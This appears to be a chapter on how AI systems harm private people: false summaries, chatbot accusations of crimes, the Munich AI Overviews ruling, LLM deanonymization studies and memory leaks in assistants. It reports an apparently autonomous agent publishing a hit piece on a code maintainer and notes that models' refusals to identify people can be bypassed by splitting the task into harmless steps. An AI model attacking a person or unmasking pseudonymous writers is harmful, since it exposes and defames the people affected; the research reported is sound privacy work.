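Rewriting can also remove a speaker's doubt or the date of an event. If a member of Joanne's forum writes, "I think they gave me the wrong dose, but I was barely conscious," a summary of opinions about the hospital may reduce this to "patients report dosing errors", dropping her doubt and turning one speaker into several. Joanne's review complains of a seam that split in March. If the maker changes the stitching in June, a present-tense summary turns her accurate complaint into a false one about the blankets now on sale. Summaries have to be short, and "I think" and "in March" are among the easiest words to leave out.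 Human writers make these mistakes too.

The links beside an answer are a weaker safeguard than they appear. Google displays summaries called AI Overviews with its search results. According to LG München I (2026), a judgment of a Munich regional court, clicking the symbol beside a part of the summary opens a box of search results that may be relevant to that part. The text did not necessarily come from those results. The startup Oumi analysed AI Overviews running on Google's Gemini 3 model and found that 91 per cent of the answers were correct, but that the linked pages did not support 56 per cent of those correct answers, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Only about 40 per cent of all the answers were therefore both correct and supported by their links.

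### An old joke about pizza

In May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews to the American public, one overview advised people to mix non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to make it tackier. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews under fire for giving dangerous and wrong answers* reports that the advice apparently came from an 11-year-old Reddit comment. Another overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day, advice that came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

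The retrieval had worked in a narrow sense, since both the comment and the question were about pizza sauce. A reader on Reddit could see that the glue suggestion came from a stranger with a username, could read the replies, and would take it as a joke. Google's answer kept the advice but left out the stranger, the year and the setting, which were the only signs that he was joking.

Google responded that the examples came from "extremely rare queries" and that the vast majority of its overviews were of high quality. Search Engine Land's editor found this an odd excuse, because Google had said only days earlier that 15 per cent of searches are new. The excuse is even weaker when the search is about a private individual, because almost any question about Joanne is a rare query. Only two or three pages may match it, and if one of them is a joke or a mistake, the system has little else to use.

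### The reporter who became the defendant

Martin Bernklau spent years reporting on trials in and around Tübingen, in southern Germany. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to see what it would say about the articles on his culture blog. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* quotes the answer, which described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau who had been accused of abusing children and had confessed in court, ashamed and remorseful. Copilot also falsely described him as an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and an undertaker who exploited grieving women. It said it was unfortunate that someone with such a past had a family. It also gave Bernklau's real full address and telephone number, and offered directions to his home.

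(A later article, heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, attributes these answers to ChatGPT. The chatbot was Copilot.)

Bernklau had covered trials for abuse, violence and fraud, and he suspects that Copilot put him in the place of the defendants. In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne argues that Bernklau's name appeared above so many crime articles in the training data that words about crime became the most likely ones to follow it. But Thorne only presumes that the articles were in the training data, and Copilot also searched the web, so the error could have come from retrieval instead. German newspapers usually withhold or shorten defendants' names, so the reporter's byline may be the only full name on the page. An article might begin "By Martin Bernklau" and then report that "the 54-year-old" confessed, without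 naming the defendant. This could mislead a system during training or retrieval, though nobody has shown that either happened here.

Copilot's sources were no help in finding out. The Decoder lists four videos that Copilot cited, and only the last was Bernklau's. The others showed the opening of a Hitler museum, the Nuremberg trials, and the footballer Per Mertesacker singing the national anthem.

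Martin Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the public prosecutor in Tübingen declined to act because no real person had written the accusations. After a data protection officer from the Bavarian state office contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared for a few days and then returned. By late September 2024, Copilot was answering questions about him by describing the error and stating that he was innocent, so a stranger who asked who he was would now learn about the accusations before anything else. Thorne writes that Microsoft engineered this response, while the answer The Decoder received drew on a report by the broadcaster SWR.

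Heise points out that lawyers and judges run the same risk, because their names also appear in accounts of other people's crimes. The names of witnesses and victims appear there too, though these people did not choose to be included.

### A rare name and no pages

A model without retrieval can answer only from its parameters. Thousands of training passages about a famous person have adjusted those parameters towards the same few facts. A private individual's name may have appeared a handful of times or not at all, so it does little to narrow down the answer, and the model falls back on what usually follows similar text. The question "Who is", followed by a full name, calls for a short biography. Most published biographies are of notable people, and other people tend to get into the news through an accident or a crime. This is a guess about the training data, but it would explain why a question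 about an unknown person might bring up a tragedy.

Each word of the answer narrows the choice of the next. Once the text includes the phrase "gained attention due to a tragic event", an event has to follow, and after a suspicious death, a trial and a sentence become likely. The model can produce a date or an age in the same way as any other word, even though such details may look like a sign of research. Each step can be highly probable even when the whole story is false.

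Arve Hjalmar Holmen lives in Norway, has never held public office and is not well known. noyb (2025), a digital rights group in Vienna that filed a complaint on his behalf, calls him a "regular person" whom nobody has ever accused of a crime. In August 2024 he asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The answer described a man who had gained attention because his two sons, aged 7 and 10, were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to the answer, a court had convicted Holmen of murdering them and attempting to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. The answer also described the local community's shock and wide media coverage.

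The crime never happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and does have three sons, and the age gap between two of them was close to the one in the answer. "Some think that there is no smoke without fire," he told reporters, and he was most afraid that somebody could read the answer and believe it. His fear is reasonable, because a neighbour who knew that he came from Trondheim and had three sons would have had grounds for thinking the answer was about him and not a namesake.

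Nobody outside OpenAI knows where the true details came from. They may have come from a page in the training data that mentioned Holmen's family. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting his name with a murder. This makes a mix-up with a namesake less likely but doesn't explain how the model got the town and the sons right.

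Another possibility is that Holmen supplied the details himself. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, he had made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and had received "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". Noyb says that ChatGPT's memory feature was off, but even with memory off, a model normally receives the earlier messages in the current conversation. If he had mentioned his home town or his sons in those messages, the details would have been in the model's prompt. Noyb acknowledged that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer, and it has published only a screenshot of the accusation, not the whole conversation.

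The correct details could also have been partly luck. A model that picked Norwegian towns in proportion to their population would name Trondheim about once in 26 attempts, and it would also have to guess three children, all boys. Such a match is unlikely for any one person, but a great many people have asked chatbots about themselves, and those whose false answers resemble their real lives are the most likely to complain.

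Noyb also says that the false answer could be reproduced from other accounts, though it has shared no evidence of this. The Decoder could not reproduce it with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, but this proves little because OpenAI had changed its model by then. OpenAI did not deny that ChatGPT had produced the answer. It said that the complaint concerned an earlier version that lacked online search, and that this feature had since made ChatGPT more accurate. Noyb confirms that ChatGPT stopped describing Holmen as a murderer once it could search the web.

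### When the tool can't open the page

Retrieval can supply missing facts only if the system can read the page. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to it. Shambaugh closed the proposal, which was clearly AI-generated, and a blog post attacking him followed. Willison (2026) writes that the account appeared to be running on OpenClaw, software for AI agents, and was autonomous enough to respond with its own post. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* more cautiously calls it an "alleged" agent, noting that people had recently passed off their own activity elsewhere as that of AI agents. It remains unclear how much a person directed the account.

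The post gave Shambaugh's real name and described something he had really done. It also claimed he did it because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome, and accused him of gatekeeping.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute, and its article attributed sentences to Shambaugh that he had never written, including a warning that inaccurate material about a person can become part of a lasting public record. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the reporters asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to collect quotations from his blog, or even to write the whole article. His blog blocks AI agents from copying it, and he thinks the tool made up plausible quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that the quotations were AI fabrications and withdrew the article, but this doesn't confirm his account of how they were produced.

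If his guess is right, the block on his blog kept his real words out of the tool but didn't stop the tool from writing about him. Joanne could have the same problem after deleting her post, because someone who asked about her might still get an answer.

### The accuracy rule in European data protection law

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. In its complaint of 20 March 2025, noyb argues that OpenAI broke this rule. It asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a limit on the use of his data during the investigation and suggests a fine. Holmen had written to OpenAI first and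 received a template reply.

OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Lawyers at noyb reply in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that a company can't escape a legal duty by announcing that it doesn't meet it. This seems right, but the duty is only to take "reasonable" steps, and nobody has yet settled what those are for a system that composes a new text every time.

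It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to correct. Noyb argues that false data may remain inside the system even if users no longer see it. This is plausible for a wrong date of birth, the subject of a complaint noyb filed in 2024. OpenAI replied then that it could block such data but not correct it. The murder story, however, may never have existed anywhere before the model generated it. If so, there is no false record to erase, only a tendency to produce false sentences after Holmen's name, and the accuracy rule would have to apply to the output itself. Holmen can't find out which is the case because, according to noyb, OpenAI doesn't answer requests for access to personal data.

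Noyb deliberately filed the complaint in Norway. It argued that OpenAI makes the relevant decisions in the United States and that its small Dublin office was probably a formality, set up to benefit from the Irish regulator's inaction. The Irish regulator still became the lead authority, according to an entry dated 30 June 2025 on noyb's case page. In late November 2026, twenty months after the filing, the page had no later entry and listed the complaint as pending.

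### Why Mark Walters lost

American claimants have mostly had to rely on defamation law. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary that accused Mark Walters, a gun rights radio host, of embezzlement, although he had nothing to do with the case. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Thorne's article reports that Walters won, but the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025.

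Inforrm, a media law blog, sets out three reasons, each of which was enough to defeat the claim:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of fact, because he knew ChatGPT's limits and had seen repeated warnings.
- Walters did not show that OpenAI was at fault, either through ordinary negligence or under the stricter "actual malice" test for public figures.
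- He could not show any damage for which the law would compensate him. Riehl was the only known reader, and he had found out that the accusation was false before acting on it.

A private individual would not have to meet the actual malice test, but that alone would not have been enough for the claim to succeed. Whether the reader believed the statement depends much more on the facts of each case. Unlike Riehl, a landlord who looked up a prospective tenant might believe an answer like the one about Holmen and quietly choose somebody else. The tenant would have suffered real damage but would probably never learn why. A claim might be no easier under English law, which requires the claimant to show serious harm to reputation. Inforrm thinks this would be difficult if the only reader had not believed the statement.

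### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The Munich court reached a very different result on 28 May 2026. The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. When somebody typed the name of the firm's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for a scam. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps and unexpected bills for business listings based on phone calls that never took place, and advised readers on what to do.

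The overview had confused the publishers with other companies. Its first cited source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them to those companies. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, but a similar text was still appearing eight days later. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the two businesses.

German courts had long treated a search engine as an indirect contributor to any harm done by the pages it lists, liable only after somebody notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court considered the overviews Google's own statements and therefore held Google directly liable. The system had evaluated pages rather than just listing them, and had written an answer in its own words and structure. Most importantly, it had made claims that appeared in none of the pages. Google had chosen to offer the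 system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

Earlier rulings had protected search engines partly because the internet would be unusable without them, and because they can't investigate every page they list. The court found neither reason convincing for AI Overviews, since people can use the web without them and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. The court also noted that the publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims, so if Google were liable only for obvious violations, nobody would be liable for the rest.

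Google argued that the links showed readers whose information they were getting, and that readers knew not to trust AI output blindly and could check the sources themselves. The court replied that people are normally still liable for a statement even if further research could disprove it. German press law already protects people against misleading headlines because many readers read only the headline, and an overview is also complete in itself. The overview in this case gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if readers had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

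The warnings had helped OpenAI in Georgia, but the two cases differ in more than how the courts viewed readers. The publishers wanted an order to stop, not compensation, and German law requires no proof of fault for such an order. Walters failed on fault and on damages, neither of which would have decided the Munich case. The publishers received no money, but they obtained a preliminary injunction with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

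The publishers also lost on two points. One was the overview's statement that they worked with a debt collection company. The court found this too harmless to make Google prove it was true, so the publishers had to prove it was false, and they hadn't. A private individual could easily have the same problem, because many false statements about ordinary people, such as that Joanne found her blanket durable, are not obviously damaging. The publishers' other claim failed because neither overview contained the sentence they objected to.

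Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal the ruling, and said the case concerned specific and narrow errors (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). Higher courts may therefore change the result. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees the ruling as part of a trend, since a Hamburg court had already applied personality rights to something a chatbot had made up in September 2025. That same month, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview but, according to PPC Land (2026), dismissed the claim because the overview turned out not to be false.

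The publishers relied on a company's right to its reputation, which German courts developed from the personality right that protects people. The court was worried about a gap in protection, and that gap would expose people as much as companies, so its reasoning ought to help someone like Bernklau. But the court set the GDPR aside only because the publishers were not natural persons, and it noted that the regulation generally takes precedence over national law, so a person's case would not be identical.

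A person would also have to know that the false answer exists. The publishers had dated copies of the false answers in their case, and the court could see the publishers' names in the text. Holmen and Bernklau found out only because they typed in their own names.

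## Linking anonymous stories to named people

Joanne wrote her forum post as saltmarsh9, so she wouldn't find it by typing her own name into an AI search engine. The pseudonym protects her only as long as nobody can work out her name from the post. Linking an anonymous post to its author's name is called re-identification, and language models have made it easy.

### How ordinary details narrow the pool

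Suppose saltmarsh9 has mentioned in various threads that she lives in a certain town of 60,000 people, works in school transport, is in her late thirties and lost a pregnancy. With invented but plausible proportions, the pool shrinks like this:

| Detail | Share who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | | 60,000 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 30,000 |
| Is aged 35 to 39 | 1 in 15 | 2,000 |
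| Works in school transport | 1 in 200 | 10 |
| Lost a pregnancy in the second trimester in the past few years | 1 in 500 | 0.02 |

The last figure is the number of women you would expect to fit by chance. Joanne fits, and there is only about a one in fifty chance that anyone else in town does.

Multiplying the shares like this assumes that the details are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help you predict the others. Real details are rarely fully independent. If women in their late thirties were three times as likely as other residents to work in school transport, the last figure would be 0.06, which would hardly protect her from being identified. But some details, such as working for a school and having the summer off, overlap so much that the second adds almost nothing.

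*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. A zip code has perhaps eight thousand residents, and there are nearly 60,000 combinations of sex and birth date over eighty years, so most people share theirs with no one else in their zip code.

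Although Joanne Tully is the only person who fits the details, a searcher still needs a public source to find her name. There is no public list of women who have lost pregnancies, so that detail doesn't help. But a depot may list its staff online, and saltmarsh9 once mentioned learning to swim as an adult, which Joanne talks about in her video. A searcher would find her through details like these and then learn that she had lost a pregnancy.

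### The 2026 study

Lermen and colleagues had a language model summarize what an account's posts reveal about its owner. A search then found people with similar profiles, and a model compared the most likely candidates and either named one or gave no match. The researchers did not publish their code or exact search prompts.

Such a test needs known answers, which nobody has for people who are anonymous. The researchers therefore collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the remaining text to an AI agent with web search. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstained on 86. Its recall (the share of people it correctly identified) was 67 per cent, and its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 90 per cent. Among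 36 people from a Reddit careers forum, it named only 9 correctly and 1 incorrectly, probably because many of them discussed software in general terms without mentioning employers or projects.

Two larger tests used fixed pools of candidates. In one, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. In the other, they split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, discarded a year of comments in between, and tried to match each earlier half to the right later half among 10,000. They could raise precision by accepting only more confident matches, but this lowered recall.

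| Test and method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% | Recall at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, older method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, search and reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |
| Split Reddit histories, older method | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Split Reddit histories, full method | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% |

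The older method adapts a 2008 attack in which Narayanan and Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. It counts the attributes two profiles share and gives more weight to rare ones. They designed the attack for tables of ratings, so the method predictably did poorly on rambling comments. A fairer test used the same film opinions for both methods, taken from 9,781 Reddit users who posted in more than one film forum. At 99 per cent precision, the language models found 2.8 per cent of the users and the older method found almost none. Users who mentioned more films in both places were much easier to find. At 90 per cent precision, recall was 3.1 per cent for those who mentioned one film and 48.1 per cent for those who mentioned ten or more.

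A bigger pool offers less shelter than one might hope. When the Hacker News pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68.3 to 55.2 per cent. The researchers fitted the formula

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

where N is the number of candidates, so a pool ten times as large costs the searcher about nine percentage points. Extended to a million candidates, the formula gives 45 per cent, and to 100 million, 27 per cent, though the last figure lies a thousandfold beyond anything they measured.

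### Interviews given for research

The study also included people whose identities the researchers did not know. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) published 1,250 interviews in which its model Claude asked working people, 125 of them scientists, how they use AI. Anthropic recruited the participants through crowdwork platforms and says that all of them consented to the public release of their transcripts. It removed some identifying details before publishing them.

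Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had initial results within a day. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes how Li selected 24 scientists who mentioned published work and had a model with web search look for the publications. The model found the right ones for six scientists, and each attempt cost under 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author. Lermen and colleagues then tried 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, and after checking by hand they judged nine of the names correct. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted the academic's profile. That gives a precision of 82 per cent, but this figure rests on the researchers' judgement because they had no answer key to confirm the nine names.

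These transcripts are personal stories that people told an AI interviewer for research. According to Li, some scientists doubted their own technical skills, some criticized colleagues, and some described uses of AI that might break an employer's or a journal's rules. A correct match links these statements to a named person. The interviewer's follow-up questions drew out the identifying details a few at a time, and Li said in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) that people interviewed this way "may not fully realize what they have shared". A transcript that can't be matched to its speaker today may become identifiable when the speaker's next paper comes out.

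Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This is a fair answer to whether Anthropic was allowed to publish, but it doesn't settle what participants expected. The interviewer's script for the general workforce included a promise that nothing participants shared would be "personally attributed" to them, though Li quotes no such promise from the scientists' script. In Nissenbaum's terms, the general workforce participants spoke on the condition that their names would not be attached to their words, and matching a transcript to a name breaks that condition even if the searcher used only public information.

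### Wrong matches

If Lermen and colleagues had published their agent's answers, two academics would have been named as the speakers in interviews they apparently never gave. Suppose a similar tool wrongly attributes saltmarsh9's posts to Renee Pask, an invented driver at Joanne's depot who also learned to swim late. Her manager now believes she lost a pregnancy. Arve Holmen could point out that the murders in ChatGPT's answer never happened, but saltmarsh9's post is real and most of it fits Renee, so her denial may sound like embarrassment. Her surest way to clear it up would be to find the real author, which would expose Joanne.

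A large search would put many people in Renee's position. If somebody ran the LinkedIn method on 100,000 people who all had an account in the pool, at 90 per cent precision it would name about 54,200 correctly and 6,000 wrongly. At 99 per cent, it would name 45,100 correctly and about 460 wrongly.

In practice many people have no matching account, and every name the tool gives for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues account for this with a formula:

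precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match, R is the share of those whom the tool matches correctly, and W is the share of those whom it matches wrongly. F is the share of people without a match for whom it gives an answer anyway. Take R and W from the 99 per cent setting, and suppose that F is 1 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Share of 100,000 people with a match | Right answers | Wrong answers | Precision |
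|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45,100 | 460 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 4,510 | 950 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 451 | 990 | 31% |

A cautious searcher can require more confidence before accepting a match. Lermen and colleagues calculate that on the split Reddit histories, if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9 per cent of the matchable users at 90 per cent precision. By their formula, F, the share of users without a match whom the tool wrongly matches, would then have to be about one in a million. They tested only 5,000 such users, and although the tool must have made no mistakes on them at that setting, its true error rate could still be as high as about six in 10,000. At that rate, a search of a million accounts would produce about 9 right matches and 600 wrong ones.

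### Were the test accounts too easy?

A reader of *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a plain-language post about the study, objected that people who link their Hacker News account to their LinkedIn page are not hiding. The researchers concede most of this in the paper, accepting that their recall figures may be too high for people who guard their identity. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for these people, since a well-calibrated tool will abstain when it finds too little evidence. That is plausible, though a careful user might mislead the tool by planting a false detail or two.

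The interviews are the closest thing to a proper test, but scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish detailed descriptions of their work under their own names. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to link all 1,250 interviews to named people, including the thousand with the general workforce, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. The true number may be higher, since they counted only the matches they could confirm. For someone like Joanne, who has a few things online under her own name, 3.4 per cent is probably a better guide to the risk than the 67 per cent from Hacker News.

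The other main objection is that a determined investigator could always do this by hand. Lermen and colleagues agree that their models use the same clues a skilled person would. They reply that pseudonyms used to work because few people were worth the hours it took to identify them, whereas their agent costs $1 to $4 per profile. Trying to identify every member of a 20,000-person forum would therefore cost $20,000 to $80,000. An abusive former partner looking for one member could try it for a few dollars, without an investigator's skill.

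Later work supports the point about cost. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) asked an agent intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, and it matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. A Chinese news report, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), puts the cost at $16 for the agent and nearly $300 for the investigators. The agent also wrote longer dossiers, and 27 per cent of the 89 volunteers who read theirs in full thought it could seriously harm them or someone close to them. The agent started from known people, so the study shows what a searcher can find out about a pseudonymous writer after identifying them.

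Models sometimes refuse to identify people, but a searcher can split the job into harmless-looking steps, as Li did. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports no refusals when the researchers presented the task as ordinary data analysis.

### Quoting posts word for word

Researchers and journalists often quote forum posts exactly and leave out the username. This was never very safe, because anyone could paste the quote into a search engine and find the thread. If an article about hospital care quoted Joanne's joke about the parking, a reader could search for the joke, find her username, saltmarsh9, and read everything else she has written under it.

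The wording of a text can now be enough to identify its writer, even if no search engine has indexed the page. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by very active Reddit users. Without web access or a list of candidates, the model named the right username for 69 per cent of them. It also named the reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,000 anonymous machine learning conference reviews that had never been public. The models need to have seen a lot of a person's writing in training, and another Claude model identified none of the Reddit accounts that had not posted in the same forum before. The danger is therefore greater for the forum's most prolific members than for Joanne.

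Removing names from a quotation or transcript isn't enough to keep the speaker anonymous. Wen and Li built 822 synthetic interviews around real people who had described themselves on Reddit. They then took a sample of interviews whose subjects models could already identify and masked the names of people, places and organizations. At least one model still identified the subject in 85.3 per cent of them. Swapping true details for false ones halved the models' average accuracy, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Li and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, had more success with a system that masks risky passages, writes replacements and tests the result against a simulated attacker. Some researchers make identifying details more general by hand. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study with 14 participants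 in a small field, refers to participants by letter codes and describes their jobs, employers and locations only broadly.

Every change to the words risks misrepresenting the speaker. "A patient commented favourably on the parking" protects Joanne's anonymity but gets her meaning completely wrong. "A patient joked bitterly about the parking" is better, but it leaves out the joke itself, which was the best thing in the post, and readers can't check it against the original. Quoting her exactly would preserve her meaning but sacrifice her anonymity.

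Joanne is the best person to decide whether her exact words are used, so a writer who wants to quote them should ask her and explain that leaving out her username may not keep her anonymous. A stranger's message about the worst day of her life may be unwelcome, but so is finding her account of it quoted in an article. If she doesn't answer, a careful paraphrase is usually better, because few articles depend on a private person's exact words.

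Lermen and colleagues suggest that before releasing a dataset, researchers check whether AI agents could identify people in it. A journalist could do the same with a single quotation, provided the model's operator doesn't keep the text. If the agent identifies Joanne, the quotation needs further editing. If it doesn't, the result holds only for that agent, and a better one could still identify her later from the online article.

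## Assistants that carry a user's confidences into other tasks

Joanne gave her chatbot both her name and her news, whereas a stranger who wants to unmask saltmarsh9 has to hunt for clues. She switched on the chatbot's memory to avoid explaining herself every time, but it can also put something she said in January into a letter she asks for in February.

### What an assistant saves and how it uses it

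While a user chats, the model picks out details that may be useful later and writes each one down as a short sentence. ChatGPT sends the sentence to a tool called "bio", which adds it to a list kept for that user. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied these lists in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained their chat histories under the GDPR and donated them to the study.

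The histories contained 2,050 saved memories. Only 84, or 4 per cent, followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "store", and ChatGPT apparently saved the rest unasked. A keyword search will miss some requests, but it would have to miss hundreds for requested memories to make up a large share. OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks, yet 35 per cent of participants had health information in their memories. Dash and colleagues judged that 84 per cent of the memories came directly from what the user had said, so up to one in six may have gone beyond it.

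Other systems store whole conversations along with summaries, or store linked notes. Most of them shorten what the user said, which can remove a condition the user attached to it. If Joanne types "I'm pregnant again, and work doesn't know", a system might save only "Joanne is pregnant." That entry keeps what Nissenbaum calls the information type, here her pregnancy, but omits the transmission principle, which is the condition on sharing it.

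When the user starts a new task, some systems search the store for the few entries closest in meaning to the request. Others put the whole list at the start of every conversation. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) explain in *CIMemories* that this simpler method became popular once models could handle very long inputs. Either way, the model receives the memories and the request as one continuous text. In the ChatGPT template that Mireshghallah and colleagues extracted in September 2025, a heading includes the instruction that the memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed".

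### A letter to the depot

Suppose Joanne's chatbot has saved these entries among many others:

- Joanne dispatches school buses and starts work at 5 a.m.
- Joanne is pregnant.
- Joanne lost an earlier pregnancy at nineteen weeks.
- Joanne likes short e-mails.

She asks the assistant to write to her manager requesting the late shift until June. The letter doesn't need the second and third entries, but they are the most persuasive reasons for a change of shift, so a model trained to be helpful may well include them.

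If Joanne reads the letter before it is sent, she will probably notice and delete an outright statement that she is pregnant. She is more likely to leave in a phrase like "for health reasons", which sounds like ordinary politeness but may lead her manager to guess that she is pregnant. If she lets the assistant answer routine messages from her mailbox, she may never see the letter.

A rule against mentioning health wouldn't solve this. In June she may want the same assistant to write to the same manager about maternity leave, and that letter has to mention the pregnancy.

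### The CIMemories test

Mireshghallah and colleagues built their test around the problem that one fact can be necessary in one message and out of place in another. They invented ten adults with an average of 147 facts each. A program supplied names, ages and addresses. A language model then took three events in each person's life, such as an affair or a promotion, and wrote roughly seven facts per event in each of nine areas, including health, money, housing and legal trouble. The researchers wrote 49 tasks, each with a recipient, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord.

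The researchers then had to label each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. There were as many as 9,261 pairs of facts and tasks per person, so they used GPT-5 to label them. It judged each pair ten times as each of three characters based on Alan Westin's privacy surveys: a "fundamentalist" who guards everything, a "pragmatist", and someone "unconcerned". The researchers kept a label only where all the judgements agreed. An average task had about 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones. The other 56 or so were not scored.

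Each of eight models received a person's full list of memories, formatted with ChatGPT's template, and wrote every message five times. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then checked which facts the messages contained. The violation rate is the share of a person's facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where they were inappropriate. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that a message included.

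| Model | Violation rate over five attempts | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The 69 per cent in the last line is the share of a person's facts that Qwen revealed somewhere it shouldn't have, over some 45 tasks with five attempts at each. It is not the share of messages that leaked something. One leak is enough to count a fact, so the rate can only rise with use. With GPT-5 and a single attempt per task, it rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after forty, or about 14 of a person's 147 facts. With five attempts per task, it reached 25.1 per cent, or about 37 facts.

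A model may leave a fact out of one draft and put it into the next, so the chance of a leak grows with the number of attempts, as it does for memorized text. A fact with a 5 per cent chance of appearing in one draft has a 23 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of five. But Joanne sends her manager only one letter, so the single-attempt figure is closer to the chance that the fact would reach other people.

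In some startling leaks, GPT-5 and Qwen-3 revealed the case number of a divorce to a company's benefits coordinator, a suspended nursing licence to a landlord, and a withheld bonus to an emergency room. More often, a model picked the right subject but revealed too much about it. Writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 gave 81.7 per cent of the financial facts the office needed, but over five attempts it also revealed 14.3 per cent of those it didn't need. Joanne's letter risks this second kind of leak, because a request to change shifts is close to the subject of health.

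Mireshghallah and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that reveal less also do the task less well. GPT-4o fits this, with the fewest violations and the lowest completeness. But GPT-5 beat o3, Gemini, Llama and Mistral on both measures, so a model can evidently improve on one without getting worse on the other. Instructions helped less. When the researchers told GPT-5 to put privacy first, it left out necessary facts as well as inappropriate ones. Larger versions of Qwen-3 did better only up to a point. Letting a Qwen-3 model reason before it answered reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness. In a separate test, adding more inappropriate facts to the list steadily raised GPT-5's violations, which suggests that Joanne's risk grows the longer she uses the memory feature.

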